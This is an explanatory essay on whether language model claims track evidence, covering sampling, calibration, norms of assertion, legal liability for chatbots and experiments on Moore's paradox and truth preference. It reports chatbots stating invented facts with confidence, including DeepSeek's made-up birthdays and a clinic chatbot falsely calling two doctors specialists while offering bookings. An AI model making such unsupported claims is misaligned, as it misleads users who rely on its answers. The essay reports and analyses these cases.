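# Do language model claims follow the evidence? Plausibility, justification and belief

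## What makes a claim justified, and how does a language model produce one?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and much of their output consists of factual claims, such as a date, a drug dose or the outcome of a court case. Some of these claims rest on evidence, meaning information that bears on whether the claim is true and that reached the model through training, the prompt or a tool such as web search. Others lack evidence and merely fit the way people write, but the two kinds look the same on the screen. Made-up claims lack what philosophers call justification: grounds that make a claim reasonable to hold, whether or not it turns out to be true.

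In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of their co-author, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. They told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

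### From a prompt to a printed date

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic that follows. The network compresses the whole context into a single list of numbers, a few thousand long. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives token v a score, z(v), and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

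P(v | context) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary.

The exponential keeps every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores, so a token that scores one point above another gets about 2.7 times its probability.

The model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and the chatbot software picks one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one at random in those proportions, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until it draws a special stop token. Each draw changes the probabilities for all the later ones, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out. Because the draws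 are random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains.

Now suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives 3 July a probability of 2 percent, gives a few other dates about 1 percent each, and spreads the rest thinly over the calendar. The software still has to draw a day. If it draws "03", the model computes probabilities for the month given "03", and nothing in the context shows that "03" was a near-random draw. If the software then draws July, the output is 3 July. A model that gave 3 July a probability of 99 percent would have printed the same characters, so the sentence doesn't show how uncertain the model's probabilities were.

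Removing the randomness from token selection would not restore the lost information about uncertainty. Software that always takes the most probable token would print the same date every time, even though that date might have a probability of only 2 percent, and the consistency would make it look more dependable. The wording has to express the uncertainty for the reader to see it. Kalai and colleagues contrast the exact answer "September 30" with the less specific "Sometime in autumn".

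Token probabilities are difficult to read as confidence in a claim because they measure how likely a string of text is, which depends on its wording as well as its content. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) includes a calculation in which fifty tokens, each with probability 0.8, make a sequence with an overall probability of about 0.000014. That number is low because the passage is long, and it would be the same if every word were true. Asking for a birthday in a fixed format removes most of the problem, because each date then has only one spelling, but the problem remains in free prose. A credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief in the claim itself, from 0 to 1, however the claim is worded. Showing that a model has credences requires further argument.

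### What training rewards

The probabilities come from pretraining. The training software gives the model a stretch of real text and computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Aboulalaâ notes that no term in this objective refers to the world, and that high probability "means typical, not correct". A text's plausibility is how well it matches the patterns in the training data.

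Pretraining teaches more than style. Plausible text and true text overlap a great deal, and a model that correctly completes "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a harder example, in which a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 accurately. There is no such procedure for working out Kalai's birthday. Unless the date appears in the training data, 364 wrong dates fit the sentence about as well as the right one, which is why predictors have trouble with rare facts.

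Few people ever use a model straight out of pretraining. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "predicting the most likely next word" an incomplete description of most models in use, because developers then put them through post-training. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models, shows a typical sequence. After pretraining and two more stages of base training come supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) contains short definitions of methods for each:

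- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. The penalty is still the one for next-token prediction; only the text has changed.
- Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the model's own answers with a fixed rule, such as a check that a response follows an explicit instruction.

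Post-training can reward accuracy directly. At Anthropic, according to Marks and colleagues, it reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and makes inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. But a grader who checks only the final answer gives a correct date the same mark whether the model had good evidence for it or guessed it by luck.

### Lucky guesses, reasonable errors and lottery tickets

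If a fourth attempt had given Kalai's real birthday, the claim would have been a lucky guess, true but unjustified, because the model would have had no better grounds for it than for the other three.

Or suppose that a conference programme misprints the birthday as 14 October, and a user pastes the programme into the prompt. The answer "14 October" would be false but justified, because a careful person with only that page to go on would give the same answer.

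Philosophers disagree about what the grounds must consist of. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually arrives at the truth. Others require reasons that the believer could give when asked. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a reliabilist can count the answer as justified even if nobody can point to the document it came from, since models very seldom get capitals wrong. On the stricter view, the lack of a reason is a defect. The invented birthday is unjustified on either view. Both theories are about beliefs, so applying them to a model's output already goes beyond what they cover.

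Being confident of a claim is different from having grounds for it, and the usual example is a lottery. A ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets has a 99.95 percent chance of losing. Yet most philosophers who have written on the subject would say that nobody knows before the draw that the ticket will lose, and that it is improper to state flatly that it will. By contrast, someone who has read the winning number in a newspaper may say without qualification that the ticket lost, even though newspapers conceivably misprint results more often than once in 2,000. This is because the reader has evidence about this draw, which the odds alone don't provide, however good they are. Similarly, someone with no information about Kalai can be 99.7 percent sure that Kalai's birthday is not 3 July.

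Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject the orthodox verdict. In one of their cases, Miriam has bought a lottery ticket instead of saving for retirement, and her friend Lucy tells her she is not going to win. This seems an ordinary thing to say. Mandelkern and Dorst go further with a case in which Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. They think it is fine to answer "Who will win?" with "It'll be Claire", on a credence of one in four. In another case, a game-show contestant admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began, the host says a guess will have to do, and the contestant says that it started in 1760.

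If they are right about all of these, an unhedged sentence need not signal much confidence, and whatever rule governs assertion (philosophers call it a norm of assertion) is lenient. It doesn't follow that DeepSeek's three dates were acceptable. Everybody watching the game show has heard the contestant admit ignorance, so they take the answer as only a guess. But the prompt about Kalai asked for a date only if the model knew it, so a bare date in reply implied knowledge.

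Commitment is separate from truth, confidence and evidence. Someone who puts a claim forward as true ordinarily takes on an obligation to defend it, act consistently with it and withdraw it if it is refuted. For example, a colleague who gave three different birthdays for the same person in one afternoon would owe an explanation. The contestant takes on very little of this obligation.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the claim changes

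Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. This explains much of what is odd about the lottery. If the ticket had been the winner, the person going by the odds would still have said before the draw that it would lose, while the newspaper reader would have said something different.

A claim tracks its evidence if it would have been different, weaker or withheld had the evidence been different. A practical test changes the evidence instead of the facts, because an experimenter can edit a document but can't change Kalai's birthday. The experimenter gives the model a biography that lists the birthday as 14 October and records the answer, then changes the date to 2 November, attributes it to a rumour, or deletes it. If the claim tracks the biography, the model should answer 2 November, hedge, or decline to give a date.

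A single before-and-after pair proves very little in this test, because DeepSeek's answer changed twice while the evidence stayed the same. The experimenter has to compare how often each answer comes up over many draws. A model that merely copies any date it finds in the prompt would also pass. To control for this, the experimenter can insert someone else's birthday and check that the answer about Kalai doesn't change. Even a claim that passes both checks can be false, since it will follow a misprinted date as closely as a correct one.

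### Calibration

Calibration is a different test, which doesn't require altering the evidence. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, about 20 percent of the days given a 20 percent chance, and so on. For a model, the test compares its stated or internal probabilities with how often its claims turn out to be true. Pretraining tends to produce a form of calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterward.

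Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it without any evidence about the case at hand. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even without looking out of the window. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their work, that a model which gave every text the same probability would pass their own, weaker calibration test with no knowledge of the language. Similarly, a model that gives each date a 1 in 365 chance of being any person's birthday is calibrated, but if it then states one of those dates as fact, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

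A more varied set of answers can hide the same gap. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90 percent confidence. Ninety are capital cities, which appear thousands of times in its training data, and all ninety are right. The other ten are invented birthdays, and all ten are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set because 90 percent of its answers are correct, yet it has no grounds for any of the birthdays. Calibration describes the whole set of claims, so it doesn't give a person who wants to know one birthday grounds for believing that answer.

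### Hallucinations and unsupported claims

People use "hallucination", the common word for a made-up answer, in more than one sense. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood stated confidently. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude gave the name of an investment fund, all of which were wrong. The 2025 version of their paper mentions a rival definition, which counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination.

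The two definitions classify the cases above differently, so separate terms are useful. Here a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, and an unsupported claim is one made without adequate grounds, whether or not it is true. The lucky guess at Kalai's birthday is unsupported, but it is not a hallucination because it is true. The date copied from the misprinted programme is a hallucination because it is false, even though it had support.

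The choice of definition also changes what a test measures. If a model guesses blindly at the birthdays of 365 people, it will get about one right, so the number of hallucinations (about 364) is almost the same as the number of unsupported claims (365). If it guesses blindly on true-or-false questions, 50 percent of its answers will be hallucinations, but all of them will be unsupported.

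## Can a language model assert anything, and who answers for what it says?

To assert something is to put it forward as true, so that other people can hold the speaker to account for it. Someone who says "Paris is the capital of France" only to test a microphone hasn't asserted it. Many philosophers think that assertion comes with a rule about the standing a speaker needs, and that this rule helps to make an utterance an assertion, much as the rules of chess help to make pushing a piece of wood a chess move. They disagree about what the rule is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts with such a rule normative and those without one descriptive.

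### What a speaker needs in order to assert

The main candidates are these:

- **Knowledge:** assert only what you know. Nobody can know a falsehood, so every false assertion breaks this rule, however careful the speaker was.
- **Certainty:** assert only what you are sure of.
- **Justification:** assert only what you have good grounds for. This permits well-supported errors.
- **Belief:** assert only what you believe.

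A lucky guess at a stranger's birthday breaks the first three norms. A wrong date copied from a misprinted programme also breaks the knowledge norm but complies with the justification norm. We can't tell whether a model complies with the belief norm until we settle whether models believe anything. But a person who gave three different birthdays in a row would be unlikely to believe any of them, so if the norm applies to DeepSeek's answers, they probably break it.

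Mandelkern and Dorst also defend the rule "say what you believe", but they think that belief requires very little confidence. They argue for a series of increasingly strong claims, the last being that a speaker may sometimes assert something with a credence below one half. The lottery cases are part of their evidence. In another case, Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner. When a friend asks, he answers "He'll bring Indian." In a third, the host of a gala with 98 acceptances says that ninety-eight guests will come. If each guest independently has a 1 percent chance of staying away, the chance that all of them come is only 37 percent, yet the answer sounds fine. Mandelkern and Dorst also note that people can answer "What do you think will happen in the race?" with a flat "Joe will win", which would be strange if a flat statement required much more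 than thinking so. In their view, a speaker balances accuracy against informativeness, and a risky answer can be better than a safe but useless one.

The case for a stronger norm starts from sentences that sound wrong. "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" is a normal thing to say about a lottery ticket, but "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose" sounds very odd. The knowledge norm explains why, since the speaker implies that she knows something and then denies knowing it. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that predictions and guesses clash with "but I don't know" just as badly, and few people would say that a guess requires knowledge. Defenders of strong norms reply that a contestant who guesses when the Seven Years' War started would do better to say "My guess is 1760". They add that a rule can still apply when people excuse someone for breaking it, as they do when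 they let an elderly passenger jump a queue.

The two camps disagree less about chatbots than about lotteries. Mandelkern and Dorst think the standard for assertion varies with context and is low for predictions, because everyone knows that predictions are rarely certain. But people look up birthdays, so even this lenient view does little to excuse an invented one.

### Whether a model can be the speaker

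All four norms are rules for speakers. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a 15-degree room breaks none of them, because it can't follow rules. Some writing about made-up answers assumes that chatbots are different. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and treats the output as an assertion that claims knowledge.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current models assert. They require that an asserter's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it interacts with be able to sanction it. A model straight out of pretraining fails the first requirement because the function of its text is only to be a probable continuation. If developers then fine-tune the model for correctness, or for groundedness (keeping to its sources), they select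 for output that is true or well supported, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that this output may have a descriptive function.

Butlin and Viebahn think that even these models can't be sanctioned, because sanctioning a speaker takes more than correcting it. According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do learn which chatbots to trust, and human judgements of a model's answers shape it during post-training. But Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. People monitor its accuracy and it responds, yet it would be odd to say that they had sanctioned it, or that its readings were now assertions. Losing credibility isn't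 bad for the thermometer, because it has no interests. To have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that present chatbots meet either condition.

On this view, whether fine-tuned models can assert anything depends on whether they have interests, and we can't determine that from a record of their answers. A chatbot without interests could behave exactly as a committed speaker should and still not be asserting anything.

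Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of the ethics of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a joint activity in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari gives the name "discursive respect" to the attitude this involves: a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the exchange, and to act accordingly. Condensed, the argument runs:

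1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in successful assertions, and that requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
4. Therefore present-day models can't assert.

The argument requires only the ability to cooperate, so liars, who assert things without being cooperative, are not a counterexample. The argument depends mostly on step 2. Almotahari supports that step with a principle of reciprocity, on which anyone who benefits from a partner's respect in a joint undertaking and gives none back is mooching. If chatbots respected their users, the users would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that users owe chatbots no respect, and infers that chatbots have none for their users. This inference draws a conclusion about chatbots from a moral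 claim about users, so anyone unsure what people owe to chatbots should be just as unsure of the conclusion.

The argument is more useful against a fallback position. Freiman and Miller, philosophers whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement counts as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing from both. One could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" and say that the difference is only verbal. Almotahari answers that the passengers may learn in different ways. They take the employee's word, but they may treat the computer like a reliable clock. Someone who treats a chatbot that way has to know how reliable it is on that kind of question, and the sentence on the screen doesn't show this.

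Williams and Bayne think that both sides are partly right. Chatbots seem to ask, warn, pretend and state, and people worry about a falsehood in a factual answer but not in a story they requested. Chatbots also explain their claims and often retract them when challenged. But it is doubtful how far they understand their words, form beliefs and intentions, or keep track of what a listener thinks. Williams and Bayne therefore treat assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" has a shaky grasp of the words and almost no stake in being credible, yet is close to asserting something. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths from a toddler's. The self-cleaning thermometer doesn't qualify, because it can't defend its readings or switch from stating to asking.

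Green and Michel object to partial speech acts. In their view, someone either has promised, asserted or bet, or has not. Cappelen and Dever suggest a more radical change in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They think philosophers have modelled their theories too closely on human beings, and that a more abstract notion of assertion could be made to fit AI. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever haven't built this theory or shown that it improves on the existing ones. The view that assertion comes in degrees better describes what chatbots do at present, but it doesn't help a user who has acted on a false answer and wants to know whom to hold responsible.

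### The company as speaker

Parents usually answer for what their toddlers say. In 2013 the philosopher P. J. Nickel proposed something similar for machines. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she makes is her father's. In the same way, a company could make a proxy assertion through its chatbot, and the chatbot would need no beliefs or interests of its own.

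Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot often has no obvious counterpart to the father. No one at DeepSeek, for example, had a view about Adam Kalai's birthday. The idea works better where an organisation endorses everything a system puts out, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that issues traffic fines by machine. Butlin and Viebahn raise a difficulty that applies even there. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, but a chatbot composes its own sentences, which makes it more like a spokesman who chooses his own words. Such a spokesman makes assertions himself, about what his employer thinks, so a chatbot in that role would need the capacities that are in dispute.

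The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided a case of this kind on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025 a visitor to its website asked the chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. Asked for their exact titles, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", and later in "aesthetic treatments". Neither title exists, and neither doctor had completed any specialist training. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

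Aesthetify argued that these were not its statements. Its website had never called the two doctors specialists, and the company said that the contractor had trained the bot only on website texts and similar material, none of it false on this point. The bot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided on any answer. The court accepted that no one had decided on the individual answers but still found against the company. It held that the chatbot was Aesthetify's technical means of communicating with customers, not a third party, so the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. The company had easily fixed the problem after the complaint, which the court treated as evidence of control. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know to check what an AI tells them, observing that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines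 make fewer mistakes. It left open what would follow if a user had provoked the false answer with a loaded question.

The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court's reasoning agrees with that of a Canadian tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger in 2024. That tribunal called the argument that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. A 2025 California statute bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

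The Hamm court held the company responsible for a claim that nobody there had made, believed or had evidence for, and it didn't need a theory of assertion to do so. Legal responsibility can therefore exist where no speaker meets any of the four norms. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) favours treating an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, like an employee who signs contracts in the company's name. This legal approach differs from the court's but has much the same result.

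Liability gives companies a reason to prevent false claims, but not necessarily to connect claims with evidence. Aesthetify instructed its bot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and added a filter that suppresses the word in its output. The filter would also block the word in a true statement about a colleague who was a specialist. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a requirement closer to justification. A system may give a flat yes or no in a high-stakes matter, such as whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt, only with a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and citizens can challenge.

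### Moore's paradox

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who assert things, and researchers can test what models have learned from it, whether or not they can assert anything themselves. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half from a sheet of paper. To notice the difference, a listener must attend to what the speaker is doing as well as to what the words mean.

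In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues published the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. From 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they built sentences that ended in "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean version), "but that's okay" (a coherent control) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). They told the models that someone named Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

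In the next setting, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, compared with Robin asserting the same sentence. "Reasoning on" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

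| Sentence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent control | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

With reasoning on, the classroom setting alone makes little difference, so most of the 53 points come from the switch between asserting and reading. With reasoning off, the setting makes every kind of sentence more acceptable, so its effect is harder to separate from that of the switch.

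A model could produce these results from textbook knowledge, and the Qwen models and Haiku did mention Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. So Zheng and colleagues tested whether the judgements follow from a picture of the speaker. They used a standard model of communication, in which a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

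Here L(s | u) is the probability that Robin is in situation s, given that she said u. It is proportional to the probability of the situation beforehand, P(s), times the probability that a speaker in that situation would say u. If she would never say u in some situation, the second factor is zero, so a consistent listener has to rule that situation out.

The researchers drew up 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. To find the norm behind these ratings, the researchers compared them with artificial speakers, whose probability of saying sentence u in situation s is S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u). A is 1 if the norm permits the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of situations in which the sentence is literally true, so the speaker favours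 more informative sentences. In a simplified version with four situations, a Robin who is reading aloud may say either "p" or "p, but I don't believe that". The plain sentence is true in three situations and the Moorean one in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, and their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60.

One situation separates the justification norm from the belief norm. Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, and it is, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. The justification norm lets her say that it is safe, while the belief norm lets her say that it isn't. With one undetermined exception, every model treated "it isn't safe" as something she could say, despite her evidence. Across all the situations, the Qwen and Gemma families and Haiku agreed best with the belief norm, while the K2 family, with reasoning on, fitted both norms equally well. The knowledge norm,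 which was not among the candidates, would also forbid Robin from saying "it isn't safe", because that is false.

These ratings concern what Robin would say. They test how well models understand assertion, but they aren't evidence of whether the models themselves are honest or assert only what they believe.

The models' judgements as listeners didn't follow from their own judgements about what the speaker would say. In the skywalk case, most models judged that Robin wouldn't say the Moorean sentence. But when they were given the sentence and had to rate which situation she was in, the same models treated the skywalk case as a real possibility. With reasoning on, each model family accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations in which, by its own judgement, the speaker wouldn't have said the sentence, compared with 2 to 34 percent with reasoning off. Only one model's listener judgements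 matched its speaker judgements in every situation with reasoning on. Zheng and colleagues didn't run this part of the test on people, so nobody knows whether human listeners would be more consistent.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they often relied on remembered rules instead, although such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. When the sentence came without context, 70 percent of the reasoning traces went straight from a rule such as "sincere assertion implies belief" to rejecting the sentence.

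In the skywalk and reading-aloud cases, the models mostly accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for instance as a report of what was in Robin's notes. No model reasoned in any of the traces from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert. Claude Haiku cited the rule in every skywalk trace and rejected the sentence on that ground alone in about half of them.

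## Does learning to predict text make a model follow the evidence?

Some critics of language models think that the training objective alone settles whether a model's claims follow the evidence. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and plenty of predictable text is false, or true only by luck. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next.
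2. A continuation can be likely without being true, and without anyone having evidence for it.
3. A model learns only what its training rewards, so nothing inside it separates true or well-supported continuations from merely likely ones.
4. Post-training, search tools and human review don't change this.
5. Therefore a model's claims follow plausibility and don't track their justification.

Nobody disputes the description of pretraining, and the three dates a model invented for Kalai's birthday show that a likely continuation can be false. The claims about what happens inside a model, and about what later training and tools can change, are much less certain.

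### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defend nearly all of the argument. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which each token is a point, the connections carry probabilities learned from text, and an answer is one path through the graph. Nothing in the graph marks the paths that end in true sentences. They conclude that there is "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations" and that a made-up answer is a normal product of the system rather than a malfunction.

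Quattrociocchi and colleagues then compare models with people at seven stages of judgement, from taking in information to weighing values, and find a gap at each one. For example, people can suspend judgement when they are unsure, whereas a model, on this account, cannot register its own uncertainty and has to output something. The researchers call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence and users feel they know something that nobody has checked. They think Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate and calibrated, because the fault lies in how the answers are produced.

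Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that accuracy isn't enough for justification, since a lucky guess can be accurate too. But a reliabilist would still count a model's answers about capital cities as justified, because the model reliably gets them right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can deny that any of a model's accurate answers are justified only if they require more than reliability, such as an ability to test a claim and withdraw it. Their disagreement with their critics is therefore partly about what justification is, and measuring a model wouldn't settle that part.

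Measurements can test the claim that models have no internal signal of uncertainty. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which is evidence against the claim. The probabilities it assigned to the answers carried information about which were likely to be right, whatever it went on to write.

### Bullshit

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, made the related charge that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the sense defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints their abstract and Frankfurt's definition. In Frankfurt's account, a liar hides that he wants people to believe something he thinks is false, while a bullshitter hides that he has no particular interest in whether what he says is true. Bullshit can therefore be true, as when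 a student who hasn't done the reading writes an essay that happens to get the facts right.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing human-like text, and a text can be convincing without being true.

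*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature community site, objects that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. On this view, calling a language model indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Hicks, Humphries and Slater foresee part of this objection. They grant that a rock doesn't care about the truth and isn't a bullshitter, but point out that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like sincere claims. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, prefers "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which suggests that people, rather than the software, disregard the truth.

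The objection counts against the word, but the charge doesn't depend on that word. The unprepared student's essay is worthless as testimony because she would have written much the same essay if the facts had been different. A system can fail to track the facts in this way whether or not it has attitudes. Researchers can measure this failure, and some have proposed a "Bullshit Index" for how loosely a model's statements follow its internal confidence. We can't infer the result of such a measurement from the training objective alone.

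### When true text is easier to predict

A model can often predict text about the world better if it represents the world accurately. For example, it can accurately continue a worked multiplication only if it has the procedure. But people also write down errors, and the model has to predict those too. Whether it ends up favouring the truth depends on what the errors are like.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the main training texts, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so the models could not learn to favor either from frequency alone. The errors were random in one version, while in another they came from a false rule that Krestnikov applied to every problem of the same type.

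The obvious way to score such a model is to check whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose that the error in a problem could take twelve forms, and that a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution 50 percent and each wrong form about 4 percent. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model puts as much probability on error as on truth. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

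share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)), summing over every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced.

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 percent on this measure.

With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent on the stricter measure, a modest preference for the truth, and 87 percent on the one-against-one comparison. Smaller models showed no preference on the stricter measure, although it probably underrates them somewhat because they spread probability over solutions that never occurred. With the consistent false rules, the share was between 43 and 49 percent at every size, slightly below 50 because the wrong solutions were a little shorter. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. Against that rule, the model with 86 million parameters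 favored the truth with a share of 56 percent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

In larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov changed how the wrong answers in the training text were chosen. When the choice followed a pattern the models could learn, the share for the correct answer fell from 55 percent to 43 percent.

These models are small and their training text is artificial, but the results suggest what to expect from ordinary text. Careless mistakes vary from one writer to the next, so learning any one of them does little to improve a model's predictions. Writers repeat a popular misconception in much the same form, so it is as easy to predict as a fact. Correct statements of a well-known fact also tend to outnumber the mistakes in ordinary text, which makes a model more likely to favour them. Krestnikov used equal proportions of correct and incorrect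 statements to remove this second advantage. Correct statements have neither advantage over a misconception that most writers share.

Krestnikov originally proposed that models prefer truth because of compression, since a consistent set of answers would take less information to encode than scattered errors. The results of two experiments designed to confirm this turned out to reflect the flaw in the one-against-one comparison, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

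### What a predictor can learn

The premise that a model learns only what its training rewards confuses the training objective with the mechanism the model uses to meet it. Kalai and colleagues discuss a kind of language model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, that predicted each word from the two words before it. In their example, the model has to finish the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Because both prompts end in "out of", the model makes the same predictions for both, so if they are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time.

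A modern model has the same objective as the older one, but it can take the whole sentence into account. If someone changes "She" to "He", its continuation changes as well. The modern model's output tracks this trivial piece of evidence and the older model's can't, so their shared objective doesn't determine whether a model tracks evidence. *Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about grammar, saying that models develop internal features for syntax and word meaning because these help with prediction, although nobody trains them to represent either.

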